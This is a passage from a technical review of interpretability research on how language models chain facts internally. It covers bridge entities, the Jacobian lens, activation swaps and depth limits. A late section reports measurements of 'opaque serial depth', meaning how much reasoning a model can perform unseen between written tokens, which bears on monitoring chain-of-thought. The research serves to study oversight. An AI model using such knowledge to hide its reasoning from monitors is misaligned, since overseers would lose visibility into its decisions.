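One experiment blocked attention from the tokens of a name in the question to the false statement earlier in the prompt. M rose sharply, meaning that the model moved towards the remembered answer. Resetting the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the normal run, with the block still in place, removed most of the rise. So attention to the statement normally suppresses the MLPs that would add remembered facts to the name. Whether the model favours the prompt or its memory is therefore partly determined before any head at the last position selects an answer.

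Paraselli and colleagues ran these tests on one of the smaller models from each of three families, and mainly on the kinds of fact where results differed most between written names and pictures. The mechanism may be weaker in other models or for other kinds of fact.

### Joining several passages

Many AI systems search for documents and place them in the prompt, so the model may have to join facts from different passages. Mechanistic research on this is limited, and much of it aims to improve search systems.

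The most detailed study is by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, who examined Qwen3-4B. One of their examples asks where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. One passage identifies the author as Pope John XXIII, and another describes his life. The researchers looked for attention heads that link the description in the question to the name in the passages. For each head, they calculated

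s = ‖Σ α(j)v(j), over mentions of the name‖ / ‖Σ α(j)v(j), over all positions‖,

where α(j) is the head's attention to position j and v(j) is the information it copies from there. A high score at "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" means that most of what the head writes there comes from mentions of John XXIII. Of the model's 1,152 heads, they selected the eight that were best at identifying described entities. All eight were in layers 18 to 22 of 36.

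Replacing the output of these heads with its average lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 19.7% on two-hop questions that only described the bridge entity. When the question named the bridge entity, accuracy fell much less, from 62.5% to 53.6%. Doing the same to eight random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. The original heads evidently matter most when the model has to work out whom a description refers to.

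The model seems to do this separately for each description in a question. In three-hop questions, which have two bridges, both were among the five highest-scoring candidates in 79.8% of cases when the researchers took scores from every word, but in only 42.3% when they used just the last word of the question. Researchers who look for a bridge only at the end of a prompt may therefore miss it. The top five is a lenient standard, though. At the words describing the second bridge, the right entity scored highest 64% of the time, compared with 34% by chance.

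The heads also need the question and the passages together. When the model processed them separately, the heads kept only 29% of their advantage over chance. Consistent with this, *CAFE* (2025) blocked attention between the two documents needed for an answer, and its results suggest that a model doesn't join documents before it reaches the question. This fits a lookback, in which the model stores information and retrieves it later, once it has a pointer to it. Neither study traces how the model goes from the bridge to the final answer.

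### Joining an image with remembered facts

When a model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, it has to recognise the glacier and then recall that the glacier is in Argentina. The first step, or hop, is visual, and the glacier's identity is the bridge entity that connects it to the second.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models that accept images with versions that received the name of the pictured subject in text. They counted only images that the model identified correctly, yet 11 of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from the image than from the name. For one model based on Llama 3.1 8B, recall fell from 41% with the name to 23% with the image.

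In three models from the LLaVA family, the researchers could decode an object's identity reliably only from the middle or later layers. These layers come after the early MLPs that add facts to a written name. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B represented the object early and lost little or no accuracy, so the problem isn't inherent in using images.

The researchers then took questions that only the text version got right and copied its early MLP outputs into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the errors, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. Missing early recall therefore explains some of the errors, but most remained. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the insertion point by estimating where it would move the answer most towards the text version's.

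Slow recognition also affects how a model answers when the prompt contradicts its memory. When Paraselli and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B a false location for a building, it answered from memory in 2% of cases if the question named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture. They attribute this to the model recognising the picture too late for the false statement to suppress recall. When they copied the picture's vectors from later layers into the first layer, the share of remembered answers fell close to the level for written names. The effect varies, however, and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed little difference between names and pictures.

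Venhoff and colleagues argue that slow recognition prevents a model from using its early MLPs, whereas Paraselli and colleagues argue that it leaves those MLPs available to supply the remembered fact. The two explanations may be compatible, because the second study used Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which the first had found to recognise objects early. In these models, recognition may come early enough for recall but too late for the model to connect the picture with a written statement.

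Other errors happen before recall begins. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) identifies failure to recognize the entity as the main obstacle in questions about pictured entities. Venhoff and colleagues deliberately excluded this kind of failure. Clues to the entity's identity helped much more than general descriptions of the image, which helped only slightly.

Researchers have also begun to draw attribution graphs for images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma 3 4B links a picture with related ideas, such as Mars with a space shuttle. Features that represented both how something looks and what it means appeared only in the higher layers. The researchers tested their graphs on the simplified copy of the model, not the original, and judged the changes in its answers by inspection.

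## Does the intermediate fact cause the answer?

A bridge entity can be present in a model's activations without contributing to the answer. The experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations provided good evidence that the model used the bridge entity, but it tested only one prompt.

The main evidence since then comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. The term "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it means a shared store of information that many separate processes can read.

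One experiment shows why finding a fact in a model's activations isn't enough to establish that the fact causes the model's answer. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in an obvious but unnamed language, and set several tasks for each. With a Spanish passage, they could read the word "Spanish" in the activations about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

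A model can also use an intermediate fact that the researchers' tool doesn't detect. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines at about the right place, although the researchers found no numbers in its activations, and swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke them. When they asked the model how long a line was, they did find numbers, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had also used the count to break the lines, but in a form that the tool didn't detect.

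### The Jacobian lens

These experiments use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it turns an intermediate vector into a list of words. But the logit lens skips the remaining layers, so it can miss a concept that the model stores at an early layer in a form the output step can't decode. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating the usual effect of the remaining layers.

Suppose a researcher changes x(i, ℓ), the vector at position i after layer ℓ, by a tiny amount δ. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at that position and at every position after it. If L is the last layer, the effect at position k is approximately

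change in x(k, L) ≈ [∂x(k, L)/∂x(i, ℓ)] δ.

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one. It varies with the prompt and the positions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂x(k, L)/∂x(i, ℓ), over all prompts and all positions with k ≥ i.

For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped one layer short of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier. To read a vector x, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the usual output step:

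lens(x) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)x)).

Here W is the output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. In an invented example, moving the vector in one direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts, while moving it in a second direction changes it by 6, −2 and −4. The averages are 2 and 0. The second direction has the largest single effect, but only the first generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider", immediately or later in the text.

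Each word w has a direction at each layer, the J-lens vector v(w) = J(ℓ)ᵀu(w), where u(w) is the part of the output matrix for w. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, for very small changes, this direction raises the word's score fastest on average. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to detect a concept and to strengthen or weaken it.

The three main lenses gave different results on a question whose intermediate fact was Mars and whose answer was red. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onward. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic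 invited, Neel Nanda (2026) explains that a trained predictor also picks up associated concepts that later layers may compute. The J-lens measures the response to a change too small to trigger that later processing.

On two-hop questions in general, the J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at finding the bridge. But removing the bridge's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens direction, which makes the J-lens more useful for testing whether the bridge causes the answer.

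Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, and there are more words than numbers in an activation, so enough of these vectors together can express almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues limit the J-space to what a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can express with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. It contains almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the layers, and mainly reflects the next word in the last few.

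### Exchanging a spider for an ant

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. In its middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to get the answer, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vector.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a vector x contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction. The swap produces

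x′ = x + (1 − 5)v(spider) + (5 − 1)v(ant) = x − 4v(spider) + 4v(ant).

The new vector contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the part at right angles to both directions stays the same. When the researchers made this swap at every token position over a range of layers, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This swap is gentler than the Texas replacement, which pushed features well beyond their normal strength.

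They then ran the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top choice became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The method also works on intermediates that aren't remembered facts. In a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to use "fight" as the rhyme. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in that plan, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

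In another prompt, the model had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words for repeating the choice in the happy case and for switching in the sad case. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both cases. Nanda finds this particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for a model to represent a strategy there unless it is a step towards the answer.

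### Could the swap smuggle in the answer?

The vectors for related words may overlap. If the vector for "spider" includes a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" includes a little of "6", the swap could supply the new answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the spider swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. But swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. At these earlier layers, the model could still use a new animal to find a new answer, while swapping the answers directly had less effect, presumably because the model hadn't yet computed the original answer.

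Nanda considers a related explanation, using the example of a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The representations of "France" and "Paris" might share a general pattern for French things. The model could combine this pattern with the request for a capital and get Paris without first identifying the country. Swapping France or Paris would then have a similar effect, since both swaps would change the French pattern. He considers this unlikely in Claude because swapping the intermediate was much more effective in the middle layers than swapping the answer.

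Gurnee and colleagues report the timing result only for Sonnet 4.5 and only for swaps that succeeded, so it provides little evidence about how the model answered the other questions.

### Which part of the representation matters

The J-space contains only a small part of a model's activity, so the intermediate might affect the answer mainly through activity outside it. To check, the researchers needed a representation of each intermediate that didn't come from the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all intermediates, which left a pattern specific to one intermediate, such as China.

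The researchers split each pattern into two parts, a J-space part made from 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the pattern's variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | not applicable | 60% |
| J-space part of the pattern | about 10–15% | 61% |
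| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row helps explain why swapping the remainder had any effect. A new remainder can cause later layers to write the new country into the J-space, where the model uses it. When the researchers prevented this, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

However, holding the J-space at its original values also keeps the original country active there. The 6% therefore shows that the J-space nearly always determines the answer when it conflicts with the remainder. It doesn't show that the remainder would have no effect if the J-space contained no country.

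### One country, several questions

If the model looks up facts about whatever entity it has found, a single change to that entity should alter the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts asking for facts about France. When they replaced France with China inside the model, it gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of their paper, adds that the currency changed to the yuan. The summary argues that if the model had a separate copy of France for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

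The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each and twelve swaps per question. At normal strength, 76 of the 192 swaps made the new answer the model's top choice, and this rose to 101 at double strength.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, none of 48 for number words, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, though the new one often appeared lower in its ranking of possible answers. The best predictor of success was how strongly the original word's J-lens vector was present before the swap. The researchers can't tell whether the model works with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

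These prompts name the country, so the model doesn't have to find a bridge. They test only the second step, and they give good evidence that, for countries, several kinds of lookup use the same internal representation.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the contents of the J-space to see which abilities suffered. At each token position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each of them. They spared the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next words, because removing those might only stop the model from giving an answer it had already found. They tried three settings, which differed in the range of layers affected. Under the heaviest, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

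The same treatment had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, found answers in a passage or judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. It also affected next-word predictions for most words in ordinary text much less than it affected answers to two-hop questions. But the treated model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation and summaries.

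Anthropic also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. The paper's results complicate this claim, because the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, also fell sharply. The model could still recognise a fact among several options, but it became worse at producing one from memory. Trivia questions often describe a person or thing without naming it, so some may need a bridge entity, but the experiment still doesn't cleanly separate combining facts from recalling a single fact.

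On school maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that has written a result down no longer needs to hold it internally.

Whether an intermediate matters can also depend on the layer and the question. In one experiment, 63 prompts each implied something without naming it, the way a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implies France. Removing the implied word's J-lens vector from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model had to name something else of the same kind, such as a different country, it wrongly gave the implied word about five times as often as before. Testing only whether the model could name the implied word would have missed this effect.

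### Two intermediates in one calculation

Researchers can use arithmetic to test a chain with more than one intermediate result. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, the J-lens ranks 21 first at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the last few layers.

The researchers checked these depths without J-lens vectors. They averaged the model's activations over many prompts where the first sum was another value, such as 30, and subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21. They added the difference to the original run, one layer at a time. If the model used the new value, it would calculate 30 × 2 + 7 and answer 67. Changing the first sum altered the answer at around layer 71, but not much earlier or later. Changing the 42 altered the answer at around layer 79, and changing the final result did so only in the last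 few layers.

Nanda thinks this agreement between two methods rules out many ways the result could be spurious. He adds that the boundaries between steps may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only some of the model's layers.

In Sonnet 4.5, they used J-lens swaps to change individual parts of the same calculation:

| Swap | Calculation from that point | New top answer |
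|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced by 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps are the best evidence against the worry that the inserted value already carried the answer. Both inserted the same number, 63, but the model answered 70 when it replaced one intermediate and 133 when it replaced the other. It's hard to see how a trace of the answer hidden in "63" could produce both results, so the model must have carried out the remaining steps on the new number.

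However, the J-space doesn't seem to contain the whole calculation. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition elsewhere and only the sum enters the J-space. Replacing the 7 made the expected new answer much more likely, but 49 remained the top choice.

### What a failed swap means

Swaps failed on 30% to 46% of the two-hop prompts, depending on the model. Some of these failures may mean that the model didn't depend on the intermediate fact, perhaps because it associated the question directly with the answer. Others may come from the method, because a J-lens vector only approximates the model's own representation, so a swap can leave much of the original concept in place. Nanda expects such approximation errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because a stronger intervention also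 amplifies the vector's errors.

The success rate is a poor estimate of how often models use an intermediate fact. An imperfect tool makes it too low. It could also overstate the rate for two-hop questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that the model nearly always answered correctly and whose intermediates were single tokens.

The J-lens can identify only single tokens, which is a serious restriction because many names are longer. For a question whose intermediate was photosynthesis, it found only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages. They then adjusted the average to bring out what distinguished that word from the others.

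Using the template lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names didn't produce this change. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse when the intermediate was longer than one token, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

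This suggests that some of the J-lens's failures come from the lens itself, but the template lens doesn't completely solve the problem. It sometimes finds the answer in early layers, before the intermediate, so its vectors may contain part of the answer. That would bring back the problem the timing test was meant to rule out.

The prompt sets are also small. With 50 prompts, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku 4.5 and the two larger models could be partly due to chance. The 192 swaps used only 16 kinds of question, and the results depended heavily on the category.

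### How much the J-space can hold

Anthropic also invited a commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose work on the global workspace inspired the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the swaps as an experiment that neuroscientists would like to do but cannot yet. They question the estimate that the J-space holds about 25 concepts at a time, because several of the words may describe the same thing.

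Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support this doubt. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. A question with several unrelated intermediate facts could strain this capacity. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The result ranked near the top of the J-lens list in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when the model also had to keep another concept in mind.

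Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether a concept enters the J-space all at once or gradually. The researchers tested this by feeding the model a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 they were usually close to those for one country or the other. The model thus tends to settle on one candidate at about the depth where intermediates first become readable.

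### Tests on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built their J-lens from only 25 prompts because the original paper found that as few as ten worked almost as well as 1,000. Nanda reports that they replicated the paper's core claims, including that models store intermediate results in a form the J-lens can find. For example, tests with questions in other languages worked.

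The evidence that bridge entities cause answers was weaker. Swapping the intermediate in two-hop questions appeared to have some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and relied on closely linked pairs such as France and Paris, so the model may have needed only a general French pattern. Qwen may still use the intermediate, but the effect of swapping it could also be explained by the swap carrying information about the answer. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed to replicate, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model's weaker abilities.

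The strongest causal evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work from elsewhere that offers some support. In that work, researchers used the logit lens to find the bridge entity in the middle layers, and altering it changed the answer.

Other groups can now repeat the tests more easily because Neuronpedia offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers noticed that swaps in smaller models easily went too far, so they had to use fewer layers to get the result they wanted. A replication would be more convincing if the researchers fixed the layers and the strength of the swap before looking at the answers.

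## Do the steps follow the order of the layers, and does depth limit them?

In Opus 4.5's arithmetic, the results 21, 42 and 49 appeared and took effect in successively later layers. If models answer factual questions the same way, earlier layers should resolve the first hop and later layers the second. A model that finds the bridge entity too late may then have no layers left that can use it.

Consider "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up facts about people only in layers 3 to 20, and needs four layers to carry a name to the last token. With these invented numbers, the outcome depends on when the model finds Lennon:

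| First hop | Layer where the model finds Lennon | Layer where his name reaches the last token | Layers left for finding his wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 13 | 14 to 20 |
| Late | 18 | 22 | none |

In the second case, the model fails although it knows both facts.

### Finding the bridge too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this account on six open models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions. For each model, they removed the questions it still answered correctly when the prompt left out either the song or the word "performer". They then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

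The study used Patchscopes to try to decode "Lennon" at the last token of "Imagine" and "Ono" at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each name could first be decoded.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
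| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared before the answer, as the stepwise view predicts. The evidence that wrong answers come from a late first hop is weaker. The delay was large only in LLaMA 3 8B, and in two models the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The averages also leave out many questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge at "Imagine" for only 46% to 75% of those the models got right.

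Back-patching tests the idea more directly. It involves recording a vector at a higher layer, running the same prompt again, and inserting the vector at the same position in a lower layer. The model can then process its later result with layers it had already passed. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, it worked best when the vector went from an upper layer to a low one, as expected if there had been no suitable layers left for the second hop.

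Some of these successes could be luck, however, because Biran and colleagues tried different pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Back-patching does show that many of these models could have produced the right answer with a second pass through some of their layers. The researchers don't present it as a practical way to answer questions, and nobody could know in advance which pair to use.

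### When the bridge drowns out the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) found another source of error in questions with a different word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". At the word "mother", the model hasn't yet processed "spouse", so its upper layers prepare to output "Maria", as they would if the question were only about Mozart's mother.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on 568 such questions about people and their relatives, comparing how it ranked the right answer and two wrong ones. It ranked the right answer (Leopold in the Mozart example) highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge (Maria) highest in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, the top-ranked answer was the one that skips the first relation, which in the example is Mozart's own wife, Constanze.

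When the model preferred the bridge, the last position drew heavily on the upper layers at "mother", around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers still connected Maria with Leopold and raised Leopold's score, but the information from "mother" raised Maria's score more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the idea of hopping too late, because the second fact was available in the upper layers but too weak to outweigh the bridge. Its availability there fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models can often retrieve a fact along a second, deeper path.

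Their remedy, back attention, gives a low layer access to vectors from higher layers. The model first runs normally. An added attention step at the low layer then retrieves information from the higher-layer vectors of that run and adds it to the low layer's input. The model then runs again with this input. In the Mozart example, the last position learned to take information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and use it at layer 6.

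Adding back attention at layer 6 raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and by 30 to 34 percentage points in three other models. But the researchers had to train this component, and they compared the result with the unmodified models, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the second run.

In a smaller experiment, researchers trained every model from scratch on the same addition problems, which makes the comparison cleaner. A one-layer transformer got 83.8% right, a two-layer transformer got 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention got 93.8%. Back attention sends the input through the single layer twice, so this result supports the view that the plain one-layer model lacked a second step.

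### Answers that appear before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* found that the expected order can reverse in longer chains. The researchers applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops, and recorded the lowest layer at which they could decode each entity. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 4.61 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 10.11. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61.

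At the last token, the whole chain appeared in reverse order, with the answer first and the first bridge entity last, at layer 19.43. Biran and colleagues had already found some sign of this. When they looked for both names at the last token, the answer appeared before the bridge on average in three of their six models.

The order varied more between individual questions than the averages suggest. When the researchers could decode both the first bridge and the answer in a two-hop question, the answer came first 37% of the time, although the average shows no inversion. The share was 46% for three hops and 70% for four. The effect also depends on the model. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared well after the first bridge, at layer 9.47 compared with 5.37.

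To explain these results, the researchers extend Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall a single fact, and call their version recall-and-extract. In it, the lower MLP layers also recall facts from later hops, both at the subject and at later tokens, where more of the question is available. Attention heads then extract the answer as before. Because several routes can contribute at once, the researchers write the probability of the answer as

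P(answer) = Σ P(route) · P(answer given that route), summed over all routes.

One route goes through the hops in order, and another goes straight from the question to the answer. On this account, the usual two-hop pattern is just the most likely route, and back-patching works because the borrowed vector strengthens the early recall of later facts. The framework allows for chaining, for adding separate recalls and for shortcuts, which also makes it harder to refute.

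### Does the early answer matter?

A model might not use an answer that researchers can decode at layer 4. The wording of a question can activate likely answers before the model has worked anything out. For example, a question that asks for a continent has only seven possible answers.

Patchscopes is also unreliable in the lowest layers, where it can produce almost random text. This text often names well-known countries and cities, some of which may match the right answer by chance. Recording the lowest layer at which a name appears makes the problem worse, because one chance match is enough to lower the recorded layer.

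The researchers tried to remove such matches by discarding the 90% of Patchscopes outputs least similar to the question. They did this once across the whole dataset (the global filter) and once separately for each question (the local filter). These are the average layers for Llama 3:

| Outputs used | Two hops: first bridge | Two hops: answer | Four hops: first bridge | Four hops: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
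| All | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| After global filter | 6.34 | 12.20 | 5.93 | 5.76 |
| After local filter | 5.43 | 11.53 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

The inversion remains on four-hop questions, but it shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the global filter and to 0.78 with the local one. A more direct check would be to count how often the same answers appear when the vector comes from an unrelated question.

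To test whether the early signal affects the response, the researchers ran each question normally and again with noise added to the subject. They then replaced a single vector in the normal run with the one from the noisy run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing vectors at the last few tokens in low layers lowered this probability more than replacing those at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, replacing the vectors at the last few tokens lowered it much less.

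The early signal therefore mattered least in the model with the clearest inversion. The damage in GPT-J is evidence that something in those vectors affects the response. It could be the answer, or it could be information about the subject that later layers use to work through the hops. The results give good reason to doubt that every entity must become readable in the order of the question, but they are much weaker evidence that models answer long questions by intuition.

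### What theory proves about depth

Pan and colleagues call depth the primary bottleneck for silent reasoning and say it strictly limits the number of steps, but the theorems behind this claim are narrower.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve at any input length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on, without the number of gates growing too fast. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is probably outside the class, but this depends on an unproved conjecture. Parity, deciding whether a count is odd or even, is in the class, although Pan and colleagues list it as outside.

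The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision. The limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and only to models that must always be right and can't read their own output. It therefore doesn't cover chain of thought or rule out a model answering short questions that take several hops.

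Other results need no unproved conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that has to look up an item in one list of n entries and then look up the result in another. The layer must fail on some inputs if

H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where H is the number of heads, d the size of the vectors and p the number of bits per number. The left side limits how much information the layer can bring together, and the right side is how much it takes to describe an arbitrary list. For a layer with 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, the limit would apply only to lists of more than about 124,000 entries.

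Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to models with more layers. They proved that a model with L layers can't carry out a certain chain of L lookups unless its size grows quickly with the length of the prompt. A far smaller model can solve the problem with one more layer, or with only one layer if it uses a chain of thought. The proof shows that depth matters, but it has little bearing on real systems because it requires Hdp to be no larger than n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is now the number of tokens in the prompt and d the size of each head's vectors. For two layers, even if Hdp were only 2, the prompt would need about 10⁷⁷ tokens.

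A fixed number of layers can also do more than one might expect. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a suitably built transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points if it has at least

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer model could therefore handle 128 points. It first records which points have a direct link, then combines these links into paths of up to two steps, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, so the model can follow a path of 64 links after six rounds.

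This method processes every pair of points at once. For 128 points, it needs about two million spare tokens and some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have. But training can produce similar methods. When the researchers trained small transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, the models needed only about 4.8 more layers each time the length of the series doubled.

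Depth therefore doesn't have to limit a model to one hop per layer or group of layers. But doubling would be harder with remembered facts, because to combine the second and third hops before finding the first bridge, the model would have to recall facts about every entity that could be that bridge.

### How much computation fits between written words

Safety researchers want to know how much reasoning a model can do without showing it in its chain of thought. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest series of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between readable steps such as written tokens. They count operations on at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers takes log₂ n rounds. By this count, Google's Gemma 3 models can perform at most 4,490 successive operations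 with one billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. One step of reasoning may take many of these simple arithmetic operations.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a similar measure to open-weight models. Its value mostly followed the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

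Silent reasoning has improved much faster than that, judging by Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-4 on the questions built around facts such as Tesla's age at death. Google hasn't made the same statement about its models, but if their depth has grown as slowly, most of the improvement must come from something else, such as better training or better use of the layers.

Sheffield and colleagues expect a much larger increase in depth if developers adopt designs that feed internal vectors back into the model without turning them into words. Such a model can go through its layers many times before it writes anything.

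### Giving a model extra hidden steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined whether a model of this kind uses the extra passes to work through a problem in order. They trained a three-layer transformer using a method called CODI. The model learns to solve problems both by writing out each result and by producing six hidden vectors instead. Training pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

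Each problem starts with s₁ = x₁ and continues with

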